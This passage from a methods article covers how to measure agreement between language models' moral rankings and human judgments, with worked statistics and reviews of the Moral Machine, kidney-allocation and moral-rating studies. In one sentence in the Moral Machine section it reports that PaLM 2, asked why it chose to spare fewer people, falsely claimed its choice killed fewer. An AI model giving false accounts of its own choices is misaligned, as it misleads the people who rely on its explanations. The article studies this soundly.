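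One can estimate tau from a sample of pairs. If every pair is equally likely to be sampled, the agreement rate in the sample equals $p$ on average, so doubling that rate and subtracting 1 gives an unbiased estimate of tau.

If the ten contrasts in the Moral Composition Arena had been drawn at random, ten agreements out of ten would give a Wilson interval for $p$ that starts at 72%, which only puts tau above about 0.44. Even the poor match in the ten-item example would fall just inside that range. With 400 random pairs and 80% agreement, the interval for $p$ is 80% ± 4 points, so tau is 0.60 ± 0.08. That margin hardly depends on the length of the ranking, and would be nearly the same for 1,000 items (499,500 pairs) as for 160 items (12,720 pairs).

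The researcher has to decide whether to include pairs in which both people did one of the same acts, which make up 2,400 of the 12,720 pairs of profiles. Zhang and colleagues left these out when they chose contrasts for the models, although the ranking covers them too. If two people both enforced a rule, and one also rescued a stranger while the other had drinks at work, participants may ignore the shared act and compare only the other two. Agreement on such pairs could be higher or lower than on the rest, so the results of a test that omits them apply only to the other 10,320.

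### Sampling by rating gap

A purely random sample uses many answers on pairs that are far apart. The alternative is to divide the pairs into bands by the gap between the model's ratings, take more from the bands that matter most, and then correct for the uneven sampling. Here is an invented result for 160 profiles:

| Rating gap | Pairs in the ranking | Pairs sampled | Majorities matched |
|---|---|---|---|
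| Closest third | 4,240 | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Middle third | 4,240 | 100 | 85 (85%) |
| Widest third | 4,240 | 100 | 97 (97%) |

The ranking matched 302 of the 400 majorities, or 75.5%. Half the sample came from the closest third, where agreement was only 60%, so the tau of 0.51 implied by this raw rate is too low. Weighting each band by its share of the ranking gives (60 + 85 + 97) / 3, or 80.7%, and a tau of 0.61 ± 0.07.

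A simple random sample of 400 pairs would have had a margin of ±0.08, so the bands make the overall figure only a little more precise. Their main benefit is a usable figure for close pairs. Tau in the closest third is 0.20 ± 0.14, so the ranking orders these pairs only slightly better than guessing. For a claim about a 35-point premium, that figure matters much more than the overall 0.61.

Reweighting works only if every pair had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Zhang and colleagues picked their ten contrasts by hand, so reweighting those results cannot produce an estimate for the whole ranking.

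### Mistaken majorities and near-ties

The calculation so far assumes that the researcher knows which item most people prefer. With a small panel, the majority in the sample can differ from the majority in the population:

| Population preferring the more popular item | 5 voters | 15 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% | 98% |

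Each cell shows the chance that the panel's majority picks the more popular item. With five voters and a population split 60–40, the majority picks the less popular item almost a third of the time.

These mistakes usually pull tau toward zero. If a panel has the same chance $e$ of being wrong on every pair, whether or not the ranking is right about it, then the expected result is

$$\tau_{\text{observed}} = (1-2e)\,\tau.$$

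If a panel's majority is wrong on 10% of pairs, a true tau of 0.60 would come out at 0.48. To estimate this reduction, a researcher can give the same pairs to two separate panels. If both majorities make independent mistakes at the rate $e$, the tau between them is $(1-2e)^2$, here 0.64. Dividing 0.48 by the square root of 0.64 recovers 0.60.

In practice, panels make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where the model also does worst, so this correction is too large. Suppose half the pairs are clear, and the panels and the ranking always get them right. On the other half, the panels are wrong 20% of the time and the ranking matches the true majority 60% of the time. The true tau is again 0.60, but the observed value is 0.56 and the corrected value is 0.68. Recruiting more voters for the close pairs is safer than relying on the formula.

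If the population is exactly split on a pair, the panel's verdict is a coin flip, which adds nothing to tau on average. If a fifth of all pairs are like this, a ranking that matches every real majority will score only about 0.80. Some researchers drop tied pairs and divide by the number that remain, a measure known as Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. That restores the maximum to 1, but it also removes the pairs on which a ranking is most likely to fail. Researchers who drop close votes should report how many they dropped and give the result with them included.

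A researcher can also avoid majorities altogether by collecting one vote on each of many pairs. This estimates the agreement rate but not tau.

### Building a human ranking

Random pairs show how often the ranking is wrong but not which items it misplaces. Identifying those requires human ratings of the same items, which researchers usually get by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices.

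A simple win rate is not good enough when people judge only some of the pairs, because an item's win rate depends on the quality of the items it faced (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026, *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*). A petty rule-keeper compared only with criminals will win more often than a rescuer compared only with other rescuers. Counting the opponents an item beats can also mislead, because it penalizes items that have fewer comparisons and so fewer chances to win (Zhang, 2026, *Ranking with Confidence*).

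Some participants rush or guess. Aczel and colleagues give each person $r$ a quality $q_r$ between 0 and 1 and assume that

$$P(r \text{ ranks } i \text{ above } j) = q_r\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j} + \frac{1-q_r}{2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of item $i$. With probability $q_r$ the person judges as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and otherwise they flip a coin. The method estimates strengths and qualities together and gives less weight to votes that look like guesses. For a person with a quality of 0.5, a vote for an item with a 90% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.64, and a vote for its rival gets 0.17.

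That is sensible for judging image quality but risky for moral questions. Someone with a firm minority view will often vote against the fitted order, and the formula treats those votes as signs of carelessness. The resulting ranking would move toward the majority and make people look more united than they are. Checks with no moral content, such as an instruction to choose Option B, are a better way to find careless participants.

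### How many comparisons does a human ranking need?

Educational researchers have used this technique, which they call comparative judgement, for years to grade essays and exam scripts. They measure a scale's reliability, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between items rather than error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}.$$

$SD$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 200 Elo points and a typical standard error of 90, the reliability is (40,000 − 8,100) / 40,000, or about 0.80.

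*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per item and 0.90 took 26 to 37. Since each comparison involves two items, 160 profiles would need 800 to 1,120 comparisons for 0.70 and 2,080 to 2,960 for 0.90. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analyzed 101 datasets and recommends a reliability of at least 0.80, which usually takes about 20 comparisons per item, or 1,600 in total for 160 profiles. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of items, while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. But few of the 101 datasets had a very large number of items, and about three quarters came from education.

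These figures may be too optimistic for moral judgments. Kinnear and colleagues found three studies in which reliability stayed below 0.80 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. In all three, consumers compared foods or drinks (cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza), and their tastes differed. Close moral contrasts, where two people agree only about half the time, could resemble these taste comparisons more than comparisons of exam scripts.

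The reliability formula can also miss disagreement between groups of people. One study with nine novice judges had a reliability of 0.76 by the formula. When Kinnear and colleagues repeatedly split the judges into two groups and fitted a ranking to each, the two sets of ratings typically correlated at only 0.26. For a novel use of the method, they recommend reporting this split-half correlation as well. Because each half has only half the data, it understates the reliability of the full scale, and the usual correction is the Spearman-Brown formula,

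$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the halves. Halves that correlate at 0.67 imply a reliability of about 0.80.

Human studies should also avoid adaptive pairing, which uses earlier judgments to choose the next pairs. It inflates reliability estimates for much the same reason that it exaggerated differences between acts in the single-act stage of the Moral Composition Arena. Among the studies with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, average estimated reliability was 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it.

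### Comparing two rankings

With both rankings complete, tau needs no sampling, but many papers report Spearman's rho instead. If $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks, and there are $n$ items and no ties,

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In the ten-item example, the squared differences add up to 36, so rho is 1 − 216/990, or 0.78. Tau for the same two orders is 0.47. Rho is higher because it squares the differences, so it mostly penalizes items that move a long way, and none of these moved more than three places. A reader needs to know which coefficient a paper used, since 0.78 looks like much better agreement than 0.47. Tau is easier to interpret, because 0.47 means the rankings agree on about 73% of pairs.

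Both coefficients give disagreements at the top and bottom of the list equal weight. Suppose a model ranks ten items from A to J. One group of people reverses only the first four items, and another group reverses only the last four. Each group orders six pairs differently from the model, so tau is 0.73 in both cases.

A top-weighted measure distinguishes the two groups. Average overlap, for example, compares the top item in each list, then the top two, and so on, and averages the share of items in common. Over the top five places, it is 1 for the group that reversed the last four and 0.53 for the group that reversed the first four. Such a measure is useful when someone will act only on the highest-ranked options. But in a moral ranking, the bottom may matter just as much, because it contains the acts the model ranks worst. A researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results,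 since a different measure could make a poor match look perfect.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in either set of ratings makes the correlation between them smaller than the correlation between the underlying preferences. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the preferences, the standard correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{model}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{human}}}}.$$

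With an observed correlation of 0.70 and reliabilities of 0.95 for the model and 0.80 for people, the corrected correlation is 0.70 / √0.76, or 0.80. Even a perfect match would be expected to show an observed correlation of only √0.76, or 0.87.

The formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlations between ratings and is only approximate for rho and tau. It can give a value above 1 if the reliabilities are too low, so papers should report the uncorrected correlation too.

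The corrected correlation depends heavily on what counts as error. Asking a model the same question twice in the same words may give a reliability of 0.98, while splitting the prompts by wording may give 0.80. If human reliability is 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.70 is corrected to 0.79 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. The lower reliability is the right one for a claim about the model's preferences in general, but the corrected correlation then describes an average over wordings, and someone who uses a single wording will see weaker agreement. Correcting for disagreement among people raises a similar problem, because a model can have a high corrected correlation with the average person and still agree poorly with most actual people.

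### Does the rating gap predict the vote?

Tau counts a 13 to 12 vote and a 25 to 0 vote as equal agreement, but ratings also predict how often the higher item should win. A 35-point Elo gap implies that it wins about 55% of the time, so a divided vote can fit the ranking well. If the gaps on the five extremity contrasts were close to the average premium of 35 points, the 62.4% agreement rate was not a failure. A 24 to 1 vote would have fitted those gaps worse, although it would have looked like better agreement.

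However, the Elo gaps can't be used directly, because the scale is too narrow to predict votes on the strength contrasts. A profile that wins all 15 of its contrasts reaches only about 1179, and one that loses them all ends at about 821. The Elo formula gives the first an 89% chance of beating the second. On the strength contrasts, people chose the model winner 91.2% of the time, even though the weaker profile in the published example did two good deeds and was far from the bottom.

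The remedy is to let the data set the scale. If $v$ is the vote share of item $i$ against item $j$, the test fits a single number $b$ in

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b\,\frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(R_i - R_j).$$

There is no constant term, because two items with equal ratings should split the vote. A $b$ of 1 means that people divide exactly as the Elo formula says. A larger value means that they are more decisive:

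| Rating gap | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| 100 | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| 200 | 64% | 76% | 85% |
| 400 | 76% | 91% | 97% |

In all three columns the majority favors the higher item every time, so tau would be 1 throughout. Only the vote shares separate them.

To test the gaps, a researcher estimates $b$ from half the pairs and uses it to predict the votes on the other half. These predictions should be more accurate than those of a simpler rule that assigns the same vote share to whichever option the model ranks higher in each pair. If they aren't, the ranking may have the order right, but its gaps don't help predict how divided people will be. The human data would then not support claims that depend on gaps, such as exchange rates between lives.

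Even good predictions will miss the observed vote share for many pairs. With 25 voters and a true share of 60%, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so researchers should group pairs with similar gaps before comparing predicted and observed shares. Errors in the model's ratings also tend to make $b$ too small. Thurstone's scale of offences is a reasonable benchmark. It missed some vote shares by 8 or 9 points even though he had fitted it to the same students' votes, and a ranking fitted only to a model's choices is unlikely to do better.

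### Items the model has not seen

A model may match human answers because those answers were in its training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

Many moral test items are also public. Of the 229 acts in the Moral Composition Arena, 149 came from published psychology studies, although Zhang and colleagues rewrote them. The pairings of acts were new, so models could not have learned from earlier human votes on those profiles. But the vote counts for the ten contrasts are now public, and later models may have trained on them.

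Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models match people on new items as well as on published ones. They changed the meaning of 30 published scenarios by altering a few words in each. For example, in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", they replaced "shame" with "shave". The team recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the answers of the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on the results of psychology experiments.

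The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. After the rewording, people's average rating of the beard-cutter rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios show that the models can tell good acts from bad ones, but not that they can put 30 acts in order. People rated every original scenario either below −1.9 or above +2.3. Going by the published averages, a judge that gave every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would correlate with people at 0.99.

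The drop also has more than one possible cause. The models may have learned the published ratings, or they may have missed small changes in familiar sentences. The reworded set was also harder, since people's ratings no longer fell into two clear groups, and some scenarios were bizarre (one person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten"). Newer models may handle such sentences better. The experiment is still a good reason to include new items, because no one could have predicted the result from the original scenarios alone.

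*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) lists several precautions for researchers who compare models' ratings with human ones. Researchers can search the training data for the test items if the data are open. They can use human data published after the model's training cutoff, though outsiders can't verify the cutoff date. They can also use methods that detect whether a model has seen a particular text string. Writing new items and keeping the human answers private until testing ends is simpler and doesn't depend on what a company discloses.

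Whether the model learned the answers in training doesn't matter if the ranking only has to predict people's choices among these 160 profiles. But if the result is supposed to hold for acts outside the test, memorized answers would invalidate it.

Participants can also contaminate the human data by having a chatbot answer for them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Rilla and colleagues in which language models were involved in up to 45% of survey submissions. Suppose real people agree with the model's ranking 62% of the time and chatbots agree with it 95% of the time. If chatbots wrote 10% of the answers, the agreement rate would rise to about 65%, and at 45% it would reach 77%. Supervising a tenth of the sessions would show whether unsupervised answers agree with the model more often than supervised ones do.

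### A design for 160 profiles

A single study could combine all of these tests. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would finalize the model's ranking, using several wordings and both option orders, and publish their chosen measures and bands. They would also write 40 new profiles from unpublished acts and have the model rank them along with the original 160.

| Part | Contrasts | People per contrast | Answers |
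|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs sampled by rating gap | 400 | 15 | 6,000 |
| Human ranking | 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Pairs of new profiles | 100 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Total | 2,900 | | 9,900 |

The first part estimates tau to within about 0.07, not counting error from mistaken majorities, and gives a separate figure for close pairs. Its vote shares also provide the data for estimating $b$. The second part gives each profile 30 comparisons, which is within Verhavert and colleagues' range for a reliability of 0.90. If the researchers split the participants in half, each profile has 15 comparisons in each half. The third part has a wider margin of error, about ±0.16 if agreement is 80%, but it can still detect a collapse like the one on the reworded scenarios.

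If each person answers 30 contrasts, the study needs 330 people. At 30 seconds per contrast, plus five minutes for instructions and checks, each session takes 20 minutes and the whole study takes 110 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $15 an hour, plus a recruitment fee of one third of that pay, the human answers would cost about $2,200.

A team with less money could give 200 people five random pairs each, with no pair repeated. At five minutes per person, this would cost about $330. If people differ as consistently as they did on the extremity contrasts, the team could estimate the agreement rate across the whole ranking to within about 5 points. It could not calculate tau, because one vote per pair doesn't show which item most people prefer.

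## What have broader comparisons with people found?

Most comparisons of models with people use a few hand-picked scenarios. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on models' ethical competence and found that these papers mainly test whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen cases. Agreement on one task also doesn't reliably predict agreement on another. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight published experiments with four models and found that agreement with people varied between experiments.

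A few studies compare a whole pattern of preferences between models and people, which is closer to testing a ranking. They cover nine factors that influence whom a self-driving car should spare, rankings of eight kidney patients and of 140 moral statements, and ratings of dozens or hundreds of acts.

### The Moral Machine and its nine effects

The Moral Machine experiment on self-driving car dilemmas collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas vary nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car must swerve.

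For each factor, researchers calculate an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is how much a group's chance of being spared changes when one of its features changes, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For species it is

$$\text{AMCE} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{humans}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{pets}).$$

If people spare the humans in 80% of dilemmas that set humans against pets, the effect is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. An effect of 1 means they always spare the humans, 0 means no preference, and a negative effect means they favor the pets.

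Averaging hides how the factors combine. An effect of 0.5 for youth could come from a judge who spares the young 75% of the time in every kind of dilemma, or from one who always spares them in half the dilemmas and chooses at random in the rest. Two judges with the same nine effects can therefore rank particular outcomes differently.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, which Oh and Demberg later repeated, Takemoto (2023; journal version 2024) put up to 50,000 dilemmas to each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Most of the models broadly agreed with people, but GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than people's. PaLM 2 slightly favored saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked it why, it often answered, falsely, that its choice would kill fewer people. Its choices may therefore reflect a misreading of the dilemmas, and they aren't enough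 on their own to distinguish that from a real preference.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models. Here are some of their results, rounded:

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
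| Fit over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Distance from people, all nine effects | 0 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 1.2 |

All these models share people's strongest preference, for humans over pets. They differ much more on weaker preferences, and all of them reverse the human preference for fit people.

### What a single distance hides

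The last row of the table is a Euclidean distance. If $a_k$ is a model's effect for factor $k$ and $h_k$ is the human effect,

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (a_k - h_k)^2}.$$

Squaring removes the direction of each difference, and adding removes any record of which factor it came from. Three invented judges show what this loses:

| Judge | Difference from people | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every effect is 0.2 higher | 0.60 |
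| B | Age effect is −0.1 instead of 0.5 | 0.60 |
| C | Effect of number is 0.2 instead of 0.6; effect of legality is 0.8 instead of 0.4 | 0.57 |

Judge A ranks the nine factors exactly as people do. Judge B favors the old over the young. Judge C has every preference in the human direction but gives the most weight to obeying the traffic signal and little to the number of lives. Measured by distance alone, all three are about as close to people as GPT-4 is.

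Updates to GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern. The March 2023 version strongly preferred sparing people who crossed legally, with an effect of 0.7, but the effect was near zero in later versions. The model's distance from human preferences stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7), and a later one strongly favored pedestrians (0.7). Since the human effect is 0.1, a reversal like this would lower a distance of 1.2 only to about 1.1 if nothing else changed.

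A distance is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that answered every dilemma by flipping a coin would have nine effects of zero, so its distance would depend only on the size of the human effects. That distance would be about 1.1 based on the rounded human effects for eight of the factors, and including the ninth could only raise it. The median distances that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report, 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-source ones, look less impressive against that baseline. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, is no closer to people than the coin-flipping model would be, although it has strong preferences and some of them match people's.

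The same baseline helps in reading a newer result. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). Distance fell as size rose, roughly as

$$D \propto S^{-0.10},$$

where $S$ is the number of parameters. Size explained about half of the variation in (log) distance. A tenfold increase in size lowers the distance by about 21%, so halving it would take about a thousand times as many parameters. The simplest version of his model that allows for differences between model families gives these typical distances:

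| Parameters | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 |
| 10 billion | 1.11 |
| 100 billion | 0.89 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 |

A typical model with 10 billion parameters is therefore about as far from people's judgments as random answers would be. Smaller models are further away, but they probably don't have firm values opposed to people's. If the newer dilemmas share the imbalance that Oh and Demberg found in the 2023 study, some of the improvement with size could come from larger models being less prone to favor one label.

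According to the fitted coefficients, models that reason at length before answering were about 30% closer to people at 1 billion parameters, but only 9% closer at 100 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so a trend would be hard to detect. The parameter counts for proprietary models are estimates from the published literature.

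Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet shown what a smaller distance means in practice. Readers need the nine effects themselves to tell whether a model ranks the nine considerations as people do. The human effects are also worldwide averages, and the next section covers how much they vary between cultures.

### Who gets the kidney?

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared full rankings of the same items, using data from earlier studies of people. There were eight patients, one for each combination of three features:

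- 30 or 70 years old
- one alcoholic drink a month or five a day (before diagnosis)
- otherwise healthy, or with skin cancer in remission

In the human study, 289 people judged all 28 pairs of patients, choosing who should receive the only available kidney. Eight models judged the same pairs 30 times each. The ranking sorts patients by win rate, the share of their contests that they won.

All the models agreed with people about the top two patients (the young light drinkers) and the bottom two (the old heavy drinkers). In the middle, people generally put age ahead of drinking, but not always. Their order, going by the published description, was:

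1. young heavy drinker, healthy
2. old light drinker, healthy
3. young heavy drinker, with past cancer
4. old light drinker, with past cancer

Dickerson and colleagues' tables show that both DeepSeek models put age ahead of drinking, and more rigidly than people did, always preferring the younger patient. This contradicts the paper's statement that every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro put drinking ahead of age. The other five models did favor an old light drinker over a young heavy drinker in equal health.

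The published orders also make it possible to count how many of the 28 pairs each model ranks differently from people:

| Model | By win rate | By Kemeny-Young |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 3 |

The Kemeny-Young method picks the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices. Applying it to the models' answers, while keeping the human order the same, changes the number of disagreements with the human order for three models. Gemma goes from two disagreements to none, because its win rates for the patients involved differed by only one or two percentage points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also switched to putting age first when they received each question without the earlier ones in the conversation.

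In 19 of the 28 pairs of patients, one patient is at least as good as the other on all three features and better on at least one. Anyone who favors youth, light drinking and good health will order those pairs the same way, however they weigh the three features. All the disagreements are among the other nine pairs, which involve a trade-off. Kendall's tau on those nine is 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Llama, but even three disagreements across all 28 pairs give a tau of 0.79, which looks like close agreement. The claim that models weigh age and drinking differently from people depends entirely on the nine pairs, so an overall tau would mostly hide that difference.

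The paper also includes a test on randomly generated pairs, with very different results. In an earlier study, 132 people had each judged 40 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Before any training on these answers, Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted 56% of a held-out set, while a simple decision tree fitted to the remaining answers predicted 78%. The tree gives everyone the same answer to the same pair, so the agreement ceiling must be roughly 78% or higher. Disagreement among people therefore explains at most about half of Gemma's errors. The number of dependents, which was not a feature in the eight-patient ranking, is one likely source of the rest. When two patients differed only in number of dependents, most people favored the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor the one with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

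### Sorting 140 moral statements

The kidney rankings cover three features of a patient. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much broader comparison, in which 35 people and 12 models ordered the same 140 statements about moral values. The people, who lived in 22 countries, sorted the statements into nine fixed-size columns from highest to lowest priority. The two end columns held 8 statements each, and the middle one held 28. The models listed all 140 statements in order, and a program then divided each list into the same columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperature settings.

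A statistical analysis of people's rankings found three typical orders, which the team named Empathic Protection (closest to the views of 22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5).

To compare models with people, Zheng and colleagues made two maps of the statements. On the human map, a statement's three coordinates are its positions in the three typical orders. On a model's map, they come from the main patterns of variation across its ten runs. The team rotated one map to fit the other as closely as possible and correlated the coordinates, a method called Procrustes analysis. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. At the lower temperature, GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 0.37. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.28, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.19.

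These scores are weak evidence about whether models order values as people do. A model's map depends on differences between runs, so it can't be computed for a model that gives the same order every time. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave the same order in every run at both temperatures, so its score is undefined, even though an order that never changes should be the easiest kind to compare with a human one.

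A simpler statistic in the same paper is more useful here. The team averaged each model's runs and correlated the result with whichever of the three human orders it matched best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. This is very weak agreement, especially since each model was scored against its closest match.

The models may do poorly at listing 140 statements in order, so this result doesn't show that their values are very different from people's. When the team paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the model's average order correlated with its original one at only 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher one. If the orders from two wordings correlate at 0.20, the correction for unreliability described earlier implies that a model whose underlying order matched a human one perfectly would still show a correlation of only about 0.45. Repeatability doesn't rule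 out poor performance on the task, because a model that listed the statements in the order it received them would also be perfectly stable.

GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash are among the newest models in these comparisons, and newer models have since replaced them.

### How can a correlation of 0.95 go with large gaps?

Studies that use ratings have reported much higher agreement. In the best-known example, Dillion and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, according to Schröder and colleagues.

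A correlation depends on how varied the items are as well as on how large the model's errors are. Suppose a model's rating equals the human average plus an unrelated error. If the human averages have a standard deviation of $s$ across items and the errors have a standard deviation of $e$, then

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.95 means the errors are about a third as large as the spread of the scenarios. If the errors stayed the same but the scenarios were only a fifth as spread out, the correlation would fall to 0.52. Adding some heroic and horrifying acts would raise it again without any change in the model.

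Even a correlation of 0.95 allows many mistakes in a ranking. If both sets of ratings followed normal distributions, it would correspond to a tau of about 0.80, with about one pair in ten in the wrong order. For 464 scenarios, that is about 11,000 of the 107,416 possible pairs.

Telling good acts from bad ones was enough for a correlation of 0.99 on Schröder and colleagues' 30 original scenarios, which come from the same 464. Their published averages make it possible to check how well GPT-4o-mini, which also reached 0.99, did within each group:

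| Original scenarios | Number | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 0.99 |
| Good acts | 16 | −0.09 |
| Bad acts | 14 | 0.56 |

Among the good acts, the model's ratings have no visible relation to people's. For example, people rated trying to find the owner of a lost briefcase (3.36) above turning down a well-paid job with a weapons manufacturer on principle (2.40), while GPT-4o-mini rated the second slightly higher (3.86 against 3.64). With only 16 acts, the estimate of the correlation is imprecise, and the true value could be as high as about 0.4, but that is still far below 0.99.

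In the rewording experiment from the previous section, the changed words moved people's ratings of a scenario by an average of 2.20 points on the nine-point scale, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Centaur's average shift was closer to people's, at 1.25.

### Agreement in order and agreement in level

A model can also put every act in the right order and still be wrong about how good or bad the acts are. Suppose people rate five acts at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them at −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The correlation is 1 and the rankings are identical, but the model rates the middle act as good while people consider it neutral, and its gaps between acts are twice as large. This difference doesn't affect claims about which act is better, but it does undermine claims about how strongly the model prefers one act to another or which acts it considers acceptable.

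A study led by Matthew Grizzard, published in *Scientific Reports*, found this kind of disagreement. It compared ratings of 60 situations by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. With 940 raters, a small gap can be statistically clear, so the 52 differences weren't necessarily large.

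GPT-4o-mini also gave more extreme ratings than people did to Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios. Its ratings were further from zero for 29 of the 30 acts, and the average gap was 0.9 points.

Grizzard also found that the models used few distinct scores, which affects a ranking, whereas stretching the scale doesn't. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. With nine scores, at least 171 of the 1,770 pairs of situations must tie, so the model can't rank about a tenth of the pairs. The correlation with human ratings can be high despite these ties, because most of the tied situations will be fairly similar. Forced choices avoid the problem, but they lack the neutral point that ratings provide.

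### Do models really have stronger preferences than people?

The Moral Machine studies and Grizzard's found that models were often more extreme than people. Takemoto suggested in 2023 that models might lean toward more uncompromising decisions. The kidney study found a similar pattern across 14 pairs of patients. People went against their own majority 17.3% of the time, while the models went against theirs 0.2% to 6.3% of the time.

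These comparisons compare one model's repeated answers with an average over many people. Averaging people who disagree can produce a moderate result even if no individual is moderate. A human effect of 0.6 for sparing humans over pets could mean that everyone spares the humans 80% of the time, or that 80% of people always spare the humans and 20% always spare the pets. In the second case, each person has an effect of 1 or −1, so GPT-4's effect of over 0.9 is no stronger than a typical person's.

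Ratings have the same problem, and the limits of the scale make it worse. People's average rating for executing a squad of surrendering troops was −2.49, with a standard deviation of 2.37, while GPT-4o-mini gave it −4, the lowest possible rating. If three quarters of people had answered −4 and one quarter +2, the average would be −2.5 and the standard deviation 2.6, close to the real figures. The model's rating would then match most people's.

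Researchers can separate the two explanations by looking at individual answers instead of averages and by asking the same people similar questions several times. The right comparison depends on its purpose. If the model is meant to predict how a population will divide, overly one-sided answers are errors whatever their cause. But averages can't show whether the model has firmer moral preferences than an individual person does.

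## Is there a single human ranking to compare with?

The studies in the previous section compared models with averages, win rates or typical orders built from many people's answers. Almost any set of votes will produce an order, even if few of the voters would accept it, so the existence of an order doesn't show that people share it.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose three people each rank a whistleblower who reported a friend's theft, a loyal friend who kept quiet about a theft, and a food bank volunteer.

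| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Whistleblower | Loyal friend | Volunteer |
| Ben | Loyal friend | Volunteer | Whistleblower |
| Chloe | Volunteer | Whistleblower | Loyal friend |

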